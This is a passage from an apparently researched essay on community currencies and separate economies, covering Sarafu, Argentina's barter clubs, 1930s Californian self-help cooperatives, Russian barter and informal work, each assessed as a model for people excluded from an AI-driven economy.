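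The foundation created the money and gave new users 400 Sarafu at first and later 50. It also paid small rewards for trading, and eventually took back 2% of each balance every month to discourage hoarding. For the first few months, some savings groups could exchange part of their Sarafu for shillings that donors provided. Otherwise few people could cash out, and *Holding Periods* (2022) describes Sarafu as almost completely closed off from the national currency.

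Within those limits, neighbours traded with each other. *Circulation of a digital community currency* (Mattsson, Criscione and Takes, 2022) sorted about 40,000 active accounts into clusters whose members traded mostly with each other. The 37 clusters with at least 100 accounts contained 96.5% of all payments by value, and they matched particular localities. The average user belonged to a cluster of around 2,000 people, two-thirds of whom did a different kind of work from that user. Payment loops between two or three people were far more common than would be expected by chance. Savings groups were often the local hubs, and farmers were less central than people who sold food, ran shops or did paid labour.

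The $2.8 million averaged only about $4 a month per active account. Monthly payments rose almost tenfold after the pandemic reached Kenya in spring 2020, then fell back towards their old level by mid-2021. The Red Cross helped introduce Sarafu in a Nairobi slum during the first wave, and trade there grew rapidly. A second introduction, in Mombasa in early 2021, brought many new accounts but much less trade. As with WIR, people seem to have turned to local money when they were short of national currency, although the free Sarafu and the donors' help must also have increased its use.

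Shopkeepers had usually bought their stock with shillings and needed more shillings to replace it. One Kenyan trader, whom September quotes from an earlier study, said that once villagers know you take Sarafu, "all of them will come with Sarafu and finish your stock". Traders responded by limiting how much Sarafu they would accept or by charging higher prices in it.

Since 2023, Sarafu has let groups issue their own vouchers. *Affordances of Digital and Blockchain-based Community Currencies* (Evite, 2025) draws on two months spent with user groups on the Kenyan coast in 2024. Of 74 groups, 72 had used the vouchers at least once to keep track of shared labour. Such groups typically have 10 to 30 members who take turns working on one another's farms, and the vouchers record who still owes a day's work. Local money suits this use because the main input is the members' own labour. Even so, the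 foundation pays for the free transactions with rewards it earns in a digital currency that tracks the US dollar.

### Why most schemes stay small

Government bans account for only a few of the currencies that stayed small. The authorities stopped Wörgl's certificates and a similar currency in Germany, and nobody knows how far either would have spread. No government banned LETS, American local notes or the Bristol Pound, yet they stayed small. Benefit rules can also discourage people from taking part. Williams and colleagues found that 65% of registered unemployed members worried about how trading would affect their position, and that all the unemployed non-members they interviewed had stayed out for fear of losing benefits. People who receive no benefits wouldn't have that worry.

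Volunteer fatigue is a more common cause. If the treasurer of an average LETS had been paid the 1999 British minimum wage of £3.60 an hour for three hours a week, the year's wages would have come to £562, or 12% of everything the members traded. A network as big as WIR can spread such costs over far more trade. But volunteers also give up because a scheme isn't doing much, so fatigue may be a result of a scheme's weakness as well as a cause of it.

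A shortage of things to buy explains more of why most schemes stay small. Someone who joins a scheme and finds massages, crafts and gardening, but no groceries or rent, will soon have credits they have no good use for. One LETS member who sold arts and crafts said that her customers had little spare money, but "they've got a lot of excess LETS". Sellers then accept less of the currency, which leaves even less to buy with it. Gesell's charge would make these balances shrink faster, but it wouldn't give members more to buy. Argentina's barter clubs, which grew far larger than any of these schemes, also had trouble keeping enough goods on offer.

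Finally, members usually have a better option. When jobs and credit return, people go back to official money because it buys more. The record therefore understates how well these currencies would work in a separate economy, where nobody would be going back. Unemployed LETS members earned only 3.1% of their income from the scheme, partly because they had benefits to live on. With no other income, they would have tried much harder to trade, and a farmer in the same position would have been more willing to join them.

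But the schemes also had help that a separate economy might lack. WIR's members have customers who pay in francs, Bristol had grants, and Sarafu had donors. WIR's firms can accept a currency that won't buy imported paper, since they can buy the paper with francs from other sales. A village with no such sales could use a ledger to organise childcare, building work and the harvest if it had the land and materials, but it would still need official money for diesel.

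## Argentina's barter clubs, 1995 to 2002

Argentina's barter clubs were the largest modern attempt by people short of money to build a market of their own. In early 2002, perhaps 2.5 million people were trading in about 5,000 clubs, using notes the organisers had printed. By the end of the year, half the clubs had closed.

### From a garage to a national network

The first club met on 1 May 1995 in a garage in Bernal, an old industrial suburb of Buenos Aires. Unemployment in Greater Buenos Aires reached 20% that month. Two environmentalists, Carlos de Sanzo and Rubén Ravera, and a former businessman, Horacio Covas, invited their neighbours to swap things they had made or grown at home. *Petty Capitalism, Perfecting Capitalism or Post-Capitalism?* (Powell, 2002) reports that about 20 people came, while *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network* (Valente, 2002) reports 30.

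*El trueque argentino o la cuestión del federalismo monetario (1995-2002)* (Saiag, 2019) describes how the club worked. Members came in one at a time, put down their goods, and wrote the goods' value on a personal card in a unit called the crédito. They then chose what they wanted and wrote that down too. Afterwards the organisers copied everyone's balance into a ledger. This was close to mutual credit, and it worked well for a few dozen people. As other clubs opened, the bookkeeping became a burden, and members couldn't spend in one club what they had earned in another.

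From late 1996, printed notes replaced the ledgers. Each new member received 50 créditos. A crédito was supposed to be worth one peso, which the government had fixed at one US dollar. The notes made trade much easier. But members no longer created the money themselves by going into debt, and whoever printed the notes could create as many as they liked.

In March 1998, more than 200 members agreed to divide the Red Global de Trueque, or Global Barter Network, into zones. Each zone would print its own notes and accept everyone else's, and a joint commission would check the accounts. The commission later limited each zone to issuing 100 créditos per member, because a zone that printed too much could harm its neighbours. If prices doubled in one zone, traders from the next would take their goods there to sell, leaving less to buy at home. This happened in a similar network in the province of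 Córdoba, where two zones eventually refused the notes of two others.

The founders, who ran the southern zone, wanted to grow faster. They let almost anyone open a club. For each new member, they sold the club 50 créditos in notes for two or three pesos, though the notes cost only about 20 centavos to print. Other zones accused them of profiteering and of printing more notes than they admitted. In September 2000 the founders walked out of a commission meeting when the other zones asked them to explain their accounts.

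The network then split into three. The western suburbs of Buenos Aires formed the Red de Trueque Zona Oeste, or Western Network. Most other zones formed the Red de Trueque Solidario, or Solidarity Network, and went on checking each other's accounts. The founders kept the Global Network's name and took control of all its printing.

### How many people took part

The clubs grew steadily during the recession that began in 1998, and much faster after December 2001, when the government limited bank withdrawals to stop a run on the banks. People with savings couldn't get cash, and those who had lived on odd jobs lost their customers. According to press reports collected in *Rasguñando la lona* (Leoni and Luzzi, 2006), about 20,000 people a month were joining before the limits, and 5,000 a day joined after them.

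| Date | People | Clubs | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,300 | – | Network leaders, through the press |
| 2000 | 320,000 | About 400 | Network leaders, through the press |
| 2001 | 500,000 to 1 million | About 800 | Eduardo Ovalles, a researcher at the think tank Nueva Mayoría; Powell |
| May 2002 | 2.5 million | About 5,000 | Ovalles |
| Peak, 2002 | Nearly 3 million | About 8,000 | Valente |
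| May 2002 | 87,800 | – | Argentina's statistics institute |

The two estimates for May 2002 differ by a factor of almost thirty, partly because they measure different things. The statistics institute's jobs survey counted people who had worked for a barter club, and someone who sold her daughter's old clothes on a Saturday may not have thought of that as work. The networks counted registrations. Many people belonged to several clubs, and they had an incentive to register more than once because each new membership could bring another 50 créditos.

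Ovalles didn't explain how he reached 2.5 million, and the reported rate of joining implies a lower number. At 5,000 people a day, the clubs would have gained about 900,000 members in the six months after the freeze, for a total of roughly 1.4 million. The number of regular traders was probably far above 87,800 and well below 2.5 million, but nobody kept records good enough to narrow it down.

### A market day in José C. Paz

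Leoni and Luzzi spent part of 2002 at a club in José C. Paz, a poor district on the edge of Greater Buenos Aires. They call it El Trueno to protect its members. It began as a group of eight or ten women and had 62 members in August 2000. A year later its Sunday fairs drew up to 1,800 people.

By 2002 the club was meeting two mornings a week in a neighbourhood sports club. Two helpers checked membership cards at the door, and another read out announcements over a loudspeaker. The stalls stood in rows under signs for food, clothing and crafts. People sold used clothes and shoes, home-cooked meals, decorated jars, drinks by the glass, and bleach they had bought in bulk and poured into smaller bottles. At the fair, members could also get a haircut, have a bicycle mended or have a nurse take their blood pressure. Larger clubs elsewhere offered dentistry and car insurance.

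Of the people Leoni and Luzzi interviewed, two-thirds were women, three-quarters were unemployed, and half had only finished primary school. The group was poorer than the clubs' early members, many of whom had been middle class until they lost their jobs or businesses. One former salesman described himself as unemployed but "busy in the barter".

The clubs met only part of their members' needs. Powell surveyed about 130 people at six clubs in 2001. They typically went to three or four markets a week and earned 50 to 100 créditos, which Powell compares to a minimum-wage job. They did 11% to 25% of their household spending in créditos, and the rest required pesos. No club could supply electricity, gas or bus fares, and landlords generally wanted pesos.

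Powell multiplied 50 créditos a week by 400,000 members to estimate that the clubs traded over $1 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high. The people he met at markets were likely to trade more than the average member, and Leoni and Luzzi report that goods usually cost 50% to 100% more in créditos than in pesos. The higher prices alone would reduce the real value to between $520 million and $700 million.

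The best evidence on what people gained comes from surveys carried out in 2002 and 2003 and reported in *Secondary currency* (Colacelli and Blackburn, 2009). People were more willing to accept créditos when pesos were scarce, when créditos were cheap and easy to use, and when they had fewer good ways of trading otherwise. Those who used créditos gained the equivalent of more than 15% of the average Argentine's monthly income. For a household with almost no income, that could decide whether everyone ate. Excluding used goods, the trade added about 0.6% to GDP.

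### Where the flour came from

Members most wanted flour, sugar and cooking oil, which hardly any of them could make. Most clubs relied on members who still had some pesos to buy food in a supermarket and then resell it or cook with it. The rules often forbade simple resale, but organisers put up with it because people needed the food.

A club needed both poor and better-off members. Gómez reports in *Governance and sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems* that when nearly everyone in a club was poor, many people offered cleaning or gardening, which nobody there needed. Members wanted electricians and plumbers, but neither they nor the tradespeople had pesos for wire or spare parts. Poor members could bake bread if somebody better off brought flour and then bought the loaves.

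The Western Network came closest to organising a supply of its own. Its leader, Fernando Sampayo, found a mill that owed local taxes. The mill paid the municipality in flour, which the municipality gave to the network in return for maintaining public spaces or baking bread for schools. Network bakers made the bread, and the clubs sold the remaining flour for créditos. Mechanics in the network also built five working trucks from broken municipal ones and paid for them with ten hours of transport a week. The network's workshops produced pasta, pizza dough and furniture. Gómez, cited by Saiag, estimated that their output was worth about $140,000 a month at the network's peak.

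This was trade with outsiders, in which members used labour that a local government wanted to get flour without spending pesos. A municipality that could have robots clean its parks and bake its bread would have less reason to make such a trade.

El Trueno tried a weekly raffle. Members sold 50-centavo tickets to friends and neighbours, and the organisers used the money to buy sugar, flour and other basics wholesale. Anyone who had sold tickets could then buy the goods with créditos. The raffle worked very well at first, but within four months members had run out of people willing to buy tickets.

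### The collapse of 2002

The first problem was too many notes. Organisers had required new members to take a short course and bring something to sell, but when crowds came to join, many dropped both requirements. Newcomers spent their 50 créditos and often had nothing to offer in return. No one could check whether they had already joined another club.

People also began selling créditos near the clubs, at about three pesos for 50. This made working for créditos seem foolish, because a woman who spent days baking to earn 50 could have bought them for the price of a few bags of flour.

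Many of the notes on sale were fakes. In July 2002 a member of the Global Network said that 30 million of the 100 million créditos in circulation were counterfeit. By October its founders put the share at 90% in most clubs. Leoni and Luzzi note that all the figures on forgery come from the Global Network, which was also the largest issuer of notes. Its leaders had an interest in blaming forgers instead of their own printing, and the 90% figure is hard to believe without better evidence.

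Food disappeared from the clubs as the number of crédito notes grew. Leoni and Luzzi write that more people came as the tables emptied. A devaluation in January had raised the peso price of ingredients, so cooks stopped cooking for the clubs and sold old clothes instead. Traders who had cash customers elsewhere bought new clothes with créditos and resold them for pesos. Cecilia Vázquez, who sold cakes, told Valente that she earned plenty of créditos but could no longer buy ingredients with them, so she had to use up her pesos.

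Prices in créditos then rose much faster than peso prices, which rose by 41% in 2002. Gómez found a club where a litre of cooking oil cost one crédito in December 2001 and 3,500 a year later. Valente reports that prices rose as much as fortyfold, and Ravera told her that people were selling créditos "by the kilo".

The founders made things worse when they tried to fix the currency. They called in the old notes to weed out fakes and replaced only some of the genuine ones, giving the worst rates to those who held the most. At a public meeting in September, one of their representatives criticised a dressmaker who had saved 16,000 or 18,000 créditos, saying that members weren't meant to accumulate them. Another member answered that she had earned hers by working, and that the exchange was a swindle as bad as the bank freeze, or worse. Many people had joined the clubs because they couldn't get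 at their bank savings, and now they were losing the créditos they had saved.

Members left in large numbers. By November, Ravera counted 3,000 clubs and a million participants, 250,000 of whom traded regularly. Gómez estimates that 1,000 clubs were open in July 2003 and about 300 at the end of 2006.

### Why the clubs failed

Members began leaving the barter clubs before the economy recovered, so the recovery can't be why they first left, though that is a popular explanation. In *Le trueque argentin ou la question du fédéralisme monétaire (1995-2002)*, Saiag dates the start of the fall to between May and early September 2002, and the economy didn't begin to improve until the end of that year. The recovery can, however, explain why people stayed away in 2003.

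The expansion of state benefits fits the dates much better. The government introduced a grant of 150 pesos a month for unemployed heads of household, and the number of recipients rose from about 5,000 to 1.5 million between May and June 2002. One organiser told Leoni and Luzzi that the grant had drawn people away from barter. But El Trueno's organiser said some members used it to buy flour for the club, and Gómez thinks it reduced membership only gradually. The grant probably made it easier for people to leave clubs that were already serving them badly.

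Saiag puts more weight on trust. He uses the equation $M \times V = P \times Q$, in which $M$ is the amount of money, $V$ is how often each note changes hands, $P$ is the price level and $Q$ is the quantity of goods sold. If the number of notes doubles and the quantity of goods halves, prices rise fourfold. If people also spend notes twice as fast because they expect them to lose value, prices rise eightfold. Critics had accused the founders of overprinting since at least 1999, so Saiag doubts that overprinting alone could have caused such a sudden collapse.

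He also sees the networks' history as a conflict between central and local control of money, and thinks they failed partly because members didn't share the ideals behind either system. The Solidarity Network printed its notes locally and kept open accounts, but it collapsed too. An organiser near Rosario told him that members treated the Global Network's notes as equal to their own, whatever she said. The Global Network controlled its currency badly, so the Solidarity Network's careful control of its own didn't help much.

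Gómez asks why some networks held up better than others. She compares them on whether members accepted the rules, whether anyone enforced them, whether the network could obtain food, and how much it cost to run.

| Network | Share of members, early 2002 | Who controlled the notes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Network | 56% | The founders | Collapsed first |
| Western Network | 19% | Sampayo and his staff | Shrank least |
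| Solidarity Network | 18% | Zones that checked each other's accounts | Broke up into separate local networks |
| Independent clubs | 7% | Each club | Some lasted as small, close-knit groups |

In some of the Global Network's clubs, up to 90% of members had never read the rules or didn't know there were any. The Solidarity Network decided everything in long monthly meetings and couldn't react quickly. Sampayo kept a computerised list of members, visited clubs unannounced to trade incognito, and replaced forged notes soon after they became a threat. His network survived best, though it depended heavily on him, and he died around 2010.

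The Western Network had both tighter control of its notes and a better supply of food, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more. El Trueno helps separate the two, because it brought its notes under control but never secured a lasting supply of food. In June 2002 its organisers made everyone register again and hand in 50 créditos for stamping. The club then accepted only stamped notes and set maximum prices for basic goods. Membership recovered to about 350. But the raffle that paid for its food ran out in October, members left again, and the club closed early in 2003 while its main organiser was absent. This is only one club, but controlling the notes evidently wasn't enough when there was little food to buy.

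Ould-Ahmed (2010), in *Les « clubs de troc » argentins*, also stresses this dependence, describing the crédito economy as a small monetary world that relied on the larger peso economy. Saiag objects that peso inflation was far too low to explain crédito inflation, and peaked in April, before the clubs began to shrink. He is right about cooking oil, whose price in créditos could hardly have risen 3,500-fold without a surge in the number of notes and a loss of trust. But higher ingredient prices help explain why so many cooks and repairers stopped producing, which left little to buy with the notes.

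### The clubs that survived

Barter continued after 2002. Some networks grew again after 2006, and, according to Gómez, several thousand households still used the surviving networks in 2010. Old crédito notes stayed in use but were worth very little. In 2007, a peso was worth 5,000 to 10,000 créditos at the last of the founders' old clubs in Buenos Aires.

*Navigating the Nexus* (Raffaelli and Nowak, 2025) studies Moneda PAR, a newer Argentine community currency that keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. The currency has no paper notes to forge, but using a blockchain doesn't give members anything more to buy.

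### If the pesos had never come back

The clubs had some advantages that people shut out of an AI economy might lack. Middle-class members arrived with fur coats, furniture and toys from better times, and a little cash to buy ingredients. These stocks ran down quickly. One woman at El Trueno sold the baby clothes she had kept, then clothes from her sister, until she had almost nothing left to bring.

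A small income in pesos could have supported a larger amount of barter trade, but the grant recipients Leoni and Luzzi interviewed needed nearly all of the money for electricity, gas, water and food they couldn't get at the club. When the government announced the grant, the economist José Luis Coraggio suggested that a household could spend 20 of its 150 pesos on ingredients, add its own work, and get 70 pesos' worth of goods from a barter club. At that rate, each peso from outside would support 3.50 pesos' worth of local trade.

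People with no prospect of regular jobs would have had stronger reasons to make the clubs work than most Argentine members, who saw barter as one odd job among several. Leoni and Luzzi found no joint businesses among members at El Trueno. People who hoped to leave the barter market within a year had little reason to build something like a flour mill for it. Sampayo's workshops suggest what members might have built with more time, although he never completed the supply chain he had planned.

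Even with more time, the clubs would not have had land to grow wheat. Nearly all of them were in towns and cities, and they ran short of flour in a country that exports millions of tonnes of wheat a year. Argentina had plenty of grain in 2002, but the grain's owners could sell it abroad for dollars and had little use for second-hand clothes or créditos.

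## Unemployed cooperatives in 1930s America and barter in 1990s Russia

In 1932, Californian farmers had more food than they could sell. Unemployed people around Los Angeles offered to work in exchange for the surplus, and tens of thousands of families soon got part of their food this way. Sixty years later, many Russian factories also kept going with very little money. In both countries, production depended on outsiders who were willing to supply food, fuel or equipment.

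### Working for crops that nobody would buy

In early 1932, an unemployed veteran with a small pension carried an empty sack around the vegetable farms near Compton, south of Los Angeles, and offered to work for food. He shared the food he earned with his neighbours, and more people joined him the next day. According to *Build a Fence Around Los Angeles* (Coffey, 2023), the group had 2,500 families within a few months, and tons of food passed through its store every day.

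Tselos explains in *The Organized Unemployed, Inc., of Minneapolis* that farmers agreed because prices had fallen so low that some crops weren't worth harvesting. If a field of carrots would sell for $50 but cost $60 in wages to pick, for example, the farmer would leave it to rot. But if unemployed people picked it in return for a third of the carrots, he could sell the rest for about $33, and they would take home about $17 worth.

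In Seattle, socialists and labour activists had already founded the Unemployed Citizens' League in the summer of 1931, according to Cascade PBS's *How Seattle's unemployed survived Great Depression* (2020). The following June, *Northwest Unemployed Organize* (Brannin, 1932) put its membership at 13,000 families, or 50,000 people. Members worked for farmers in return for food and exchanged skills such as carpentry and dentistry. Fourteen branches cut 1,000 cords of firewood, using some of their own trucks and others from city departments and local firms (Kelly, *UCL Branch activities*).

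*The Unemployed Citizens League of Seattle* (B. C., 1931) reported in November 1931 that many merchants were refusing to give the league their surplus because the mayor's committee was planning its own food depots. The city later used the league to distribute public relief. According to *Whither Self-Help?* (Taylor and Kerr, 1934), self-help in Seattle turned into relief and politics, and then collapsed.

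The movement around Los Angeles grew larger, peaking within about a year at 75,000 member families in the county. Taylor and Kerr estimate that about half took an active part and got up to 50% or 75% of a minimum food budget, though the food included far too many carrots and oranges. By 1934 the county had only 14,000 members, according to a study from the time cited by Surls (2012). The two counts may not be comparable, but it seems clear that membership fell sharply.

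### What an hour's work brought in

Most members worked about one day a week, which left them time to look for jobs. They were paid in kind, and the pay was low. One organiser told Taylor and Kerr that working on farms for vegetables unfit for sale had brought in about five cents an hour. According to a 1935 state report cited by Coffey, members of California's cooperatives earned an average of 19 cents an hour, or $12.50 a month. County relief work paid 40 cents an hour, though only until a worker had earned the family's relief allowance.

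The $12.50 was between a fifth and a quarter of what a person needed for a minimum standard of living. At 19 cents an hour, earning it took about 66 hours of work a month. Earning the whole minimum at that rate would have taken 61 to 76 hours a week, even if the groups had had enough materials to keep everyone busy.

The members' age probably explains some of this. In Los Angeles they averaged 52, and many had joined because employers wouldn't hire people their age. Poor equipment also held them back. Federal officials thought a well-equipped cooperative should produce 30 cents' worth of goods per hour for the worker, after paying for raw materials, overheads and wear on machinery.

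### Gasoline, sugar and tools

Members could trade work for vegetables, but they needed gasoline to fetch them and sugar to can fruit, and utility companies wanted cash. In the autumn of 1932, the seasonal supply of produce shrank while more groups competed for it. A woman in the Compton group said of the low-grade vegetables that "after a couple of weeks, it just made you sick".

The groups began asking local businesses for bread, milk, meat and fuel. Some businesses asked for a little work in return, but others preferred to donate, saying any jobs they had should go first to their former employees. The county supplied gasoline. The city then supplied groceries, because the mayor was running for re-election against the chairman of the county board.

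Taylor and Kerr thought members learned from these gifts that they could get more by demanding things than by working for them. As Japanese growers increasingly insisted on work in return for their vegetables, the groups went to the farms less and spent more time asking businesses and officials for help. This was a sensible choice, since the farm work was worth only five cents an hour to them.

The Unemployed Exchange Association in Oakland, by contrast, refused donations. It credited members with 100 points for each hour of work, whatever the job. By mid-1934 many members were getting better dental care than they had ever had, although food was a problem because the farms were far away. YES! Magazine's *5,000 Years of Empire* describes how coordinators at one Californian cooperative found equipment through chains of swaps. If a saw needed a motor and the motor's owner wanted a piano, they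 looked for someone with a piano to spare.

The Oakland group could get a second-hand motor by swapping, but it needed outside money for larger equipment. It received $5,000 from the federal government, mostly for transport, and $7,600 for a small sawmill. It recorded both grants as loans and hoped to repay them.

Little of the early federal money in Los Angeles went to equipment. Federal and county grants totalling $120,000 provided the groups with gasoline and staple foods. Few hungry people would have turned down this aid, even though a group that accepted it nearly always lost the right to apply for its own equipment grant.

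Cooperatives that did get equipment then had trouble selling what they made. Federal rules generally barred them from selling on the open market, because private firms objected to subsidised competition. One member complained that the cooperatives had always promised that "the only thing we will compete with is the garbage can". A group could bake bread with its new oven but couldn't sell it to the public to pay for gasoline. Cooperatives could sell to other members, who rarely had cash, or to relief agencies. In late 1934 the county began paying relief in cash instead of goods, so it no longer needed their products.

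### Upton Sinclair's plan

The novelist Upton Sinclair wanted the state to supply what the cooperatives lacked. He ran for governor of California in 1934 on a plan called End Poverty in California, or EPIC. *The EPIC Plan* (Sinclair, 1934) proposed a public authority that would take over idle land and land sold for unpaid taxes, build housing and kitchens there, and let the unemployed farm it. *Time* reported that a second authority would acquire factories, and a third would issue scrip so the farms and factories could trade with each other.

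The plan was very close to a separate economy, with the state providing the land and machinery. According to a November 1934 newspaper report preserved by Papers Past, the campaign told worried businesses that the plan wouldn't hurt private industry, because industry no longer had any use for the unemployed.

Businesses disagreed. Many unemployed people spent relief payments in shops, even if employers had no use for their labor. Small businesses expected to lose these customers if the unemployed made their own goods. Other businesses feared socialism or competition from state-backed factories. Sinclair won the Democratic primary with 436,000 votes but lost the general election by about 260,000.

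The shopkeepers' objection would be weaker if people shut out of an AI economy received no transfers, since they would have no money to take elsewhere. Sinclair's claim might then be true. But his plan also relied on land nobody else was using, and he proposed it when farms and factories stood idle for lack of buyers. A booming AI economy might leave much less land unused.

Food had become scarce two years before this election, and the cooperatives were already relying on gifts before Sinclair won the primary. Pasha's *The Self-Help Cooperative Movement in Los Angeles, 1931-1940* attributes their collapse largely to the election, which led people to associate them with communism and lost them the support of businesses and officials. But the election better explains why nobody rescued the cooperatives afterwards than why they collapsed.

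Winslow Carlton, who ran California's self-help programme, proposed the most serious rescue plan. In 1935 he asked for $4.5 million to set up 100 producer cooperatives, 130 consumer cooperatives and a central warehouse over three years. The state would buy their surplus until they could support themselves. Business groups campaigned against the plan, and some officials doubted that the cooperatives could become efficient enough. Carlton resigned in March 1936 without getting the money.

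By then, federal work relief and a recovering job market were drawing men away. Those who stayed were mostly women, older people and people with disabilities, and more of their work was salvaging newspapers, bottles and clothes. The state began closing cooperatives at the end of 1937. Many members saw the groups as a stopgap until they found jobs, but about half of the roughly 100 managers interviewed in Southern California said they never expected to have paid work again. They might well have stayed if the cooperatives had offered a decent living.

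### How Russian firms paid without money

Most barter in 1990s Russia was between large firms that had lost their guaranteed customers when Soviet planning ended. By 1998 barter made up more than half of payments among industrial enterprises, according to *A Simple Four-Sector Model of Russia's "Virtual" Economy* (Gaddy and Ickes, 1998). A government commission found that the largest companies did 73% of their business through barter and other payments without money.

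Gaddy (2008), in *Russia's Virtual Economy*, explains how firms traded without money even when one side didn't want the other's goods. A factory could pay its supplier with goods it had received from someone else, or with promissory notes issued by Gazprom, the gas monopoly. Nearly every firm owed money for gas, electricity or rail freight, so notes from those suppliers were easy to pass on.

Governments were useful trading partners for the same reason, because everyone owed them taxes. Suppose a cement works owes its city 100 roubles in tax and has cement that would sell for only 60 roubles in cash. The city wants to build a school and accepts the cement as full payment. This arrangement, called a tax offset, saves the cement works 40 roubles. If the city doesn't need cement, the works can swap it for bricks and hand those over instead.

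Some of these deals crossed borders. In October 1998, Russia agreed to let Gazprom pay taxes with food from Belarus and Ukraine, according to Jamestown Foundation's *The "Virtual" Economy Lived, Lives and Will Always Live* (1998). Belarus was to pay for $550 million worth of gas with $250 million in food and other consumer goods, $200 million in government securities and only $100 million in cash.

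The government often got a bad bargain. The largest firms paid less than 8% of their taxes in cash, covered 63% with goods and offsets, and didn't pay the rest. In Samara province, a chemical plant received a tax credit worth about $80,000 for ten tonnes of toxic chemicals that auditors later found to be worthless. The province had already passed the chemicals on to the federal unemployment fund toward what it owed.

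### Did cheap gas keep the factories open?

Gaddy and Ickes argue that barter hid a huge subsidy. Suppose a factory uses gas, steel and labour worth 100 to make a pump worth 70. It destroys 30 of value and would have to close if it paid its bills in cash. But if a supplier or tax office accepts the pump at 120, the factory can report a profit of 20. Gaddy and Ickes called this system a "virtual economy" because its prices, sales, wages and taxes were largely pretence.

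In their account, the value came mainly from Gazprom, which supplied gas to firms that paid late, in overpriced goods or not at all. In return, the government let Gazprom keep what it earned from exports. Local officials went along with this because the factories provided jobs and social services. Oil & Gas Journal's *Russian economics* describes an engine factory in Tutayev that made only 222 engines in 1998 and paid its workers in coupons for its own cafeteria and bakery instead of money. A town of 50,000 people depended on the factory.

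Another explanation is that firms bartered because they couldn't get cash or credit. Russia had tightened the money supply to bring down inflation, and Martinez, in *Barter and "Magic Realism"*, describes research that attributed barter to the resulting shortage of money. Even a sound factory might barter if its customers had no cash and couldn't borrow. *Determinants of Barter in Russia* (2000), which used a large survey of firms, found that barter was linked to a lack of cash and to unpaid bills. But it also found evidence of hidden subsidies through tax and utility offsets, which supports Gaddy and Ickes.

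Firms also used barter to avoid tax. Local officials sometimes helped them hide income from the federal government, or accepted road-building and repairs in place of taxes they would have had to share with Moscow. Tax avoidance explains why a firm with cash might still prefer to barter, but not how a firm making unwanted goods got its gas.

Barter declined quickly after August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debts and the rouble lost much of its value. Imports became expensive, so Russian producers won back customers at home, and rising oil prices soon brought in more money. The speed of the decline suggests that a shortage of cash had been a major reason for barter. A cheaper rouble wouldn't have helped firms so much if they had bartered only because their products were worthless.

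The subsidies may have continued after barter fell, because a firm can pay for gas in cash and still receive a subsidy if the price is low enough. Brookings' *The Virtual Economy and Economic Recovery in Russia* warned against treating the fall in barter as proof that factories had reformed. In *The Virtual Economy Revisited* (Gaddy and Ickes, 2005), the central question is still who receives the value that Russia's oil and gas create. The shortage of cash probably explains much of the barter, while cheap gas and unpaid taxes explain why so many loss-making factories survived.

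### Potatoes from the family plot

Millions of Russian families also grew food for themselves. According to official statistics, by the late 1990s household plots produced more than half of the country's farm output by value and around nine-tenths of its potatoes, on only a few per cent of its farmland. The plots were less self-sufficient than these figures suggest. Large farms still grew most of the grain, and many rural families fed their animals on fodder they received as pay, bought cheaply or stole from the large farm where they worked.

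A typical town family's garden plot covered about 600 square metres. Planted entirely with potatoes, it would produce 600 kilos at yields of around 10 tonnes a hectare, or a little over half the calories one adult needs in a year. If the family worked there for eight hours on each of 22 weekends, it would get about 3.4 kilos an hour, not counting travel. That was worthwhile for people whose employers hadn't paid them for months, but the family still had to get bread and cooking oil elsewhere.

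The Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce had given similar advice before the self-help movement began. According to Coffey, it encouraged workers to buy small homes with gardens, partly because home-grown food made low wages easier to live on. But it warned them not to expect a living from such small plots.

### Why the supplies stopped or continued

The farmers around Los Angeles supplied the cooperatives with food because they couldn't sell it and could use the labour. Neither reason was likely to last. Higher crop prices would make the surplus worth selling, and a farmer with cheap harvesting robots would have no use for unpaid pickers. People in a separate economy might still get leftovers from a very rich AI economy, but they would have little say over what they received or for how long.

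The donors of gasoline and groceries had other reasons. Businesses wanted lower relief costs and less unrest, and politicians wanted votes. Those reasons could still apply under full automation if poor people could still vote or cause unrest. But politicians could also offer cash relief or public jobs, which most people preferred to working a day for a sack of carrots.

Gazprom kept supplying gas for longer because the government let it keep its export earnings in return. The factories had little to offer Gazprom, but the government cared about their workers. An AI company might supply electricity to a separate economy on similar terms if a government made this a condition of operating, but the members of that economy would then be living on a subsidy, even if they called it trade.

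Household plots depended less on such bargains because families could already use the land and did the work themselves. Russians kept growing potatoes after most of the barter between firms had ended.

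## Why informal economies persist

More than two billion people earn their living outside the formal economy, many of them by selling food, clothes and repairs to their neighbours. Street markets in Accra and Lima have supported families for generations without donors or barter notes. They look like better evidence for a separate economy than the American cooperatives of the 1930s, most of which lasted only a few years. But a market may last because people with formal jobs shop there, in which case it would struggle if those jobs disappeared.

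### How many people work informally

The informal economy consists of legal work and business outside state registration, taxation and labour protection. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for employment, expected 2.1 billion people to hold informal jobs in 2026, according to eTrade for all, a trade and development partnership. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* puts their share of the world's workers at 57.8% in 2024. Economic growth hasn't reduced that share lately. The share rose by 0.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2025, according to mind's news article *Informal economy and slow wage growth hamper decent work, ILO says* (2026).

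The regional figures below come from a 2023 ILO report, as given in *Counting the World's Informal Workers* by WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers.

| Region | All workers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 84.3% | 88.2% | 81.4% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 65.9% | 61.7% | 68.4% |
| Arab States | 54.0% | 43.0% | 55.9% |
| Americas | 36.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 19.7% | 20.0% | 19.4% |
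| World | 58.2% | 55.2% | 60.2% |

In sub-Saharan Africa the share is nearly nine in ten, according to UN News (2026).

These figures count jobs, and many informal jobs are inside formal businesses. Our World in Data's *Share in informal employment* (2025) defines informal employment to include unprotected employees of registered companies, as well as domestic workers. A waiter who works off the books at a registered hotel is an informal worker, but the hotel's sales are formal output, and he would lose his job if the hotel closed. A subsistence farmer is also an informal worker but may hardly depend on formal businesses.

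Informal workers produce less than formal workers, so the informal sector's share of output is smaller than its share of employment. *Informality and Development* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2014) compared several measures and put the informal sector at 30% to 40% of economic activity in the poorest quarter of countries and 15% to 20% in the richest.

### Why people work informally

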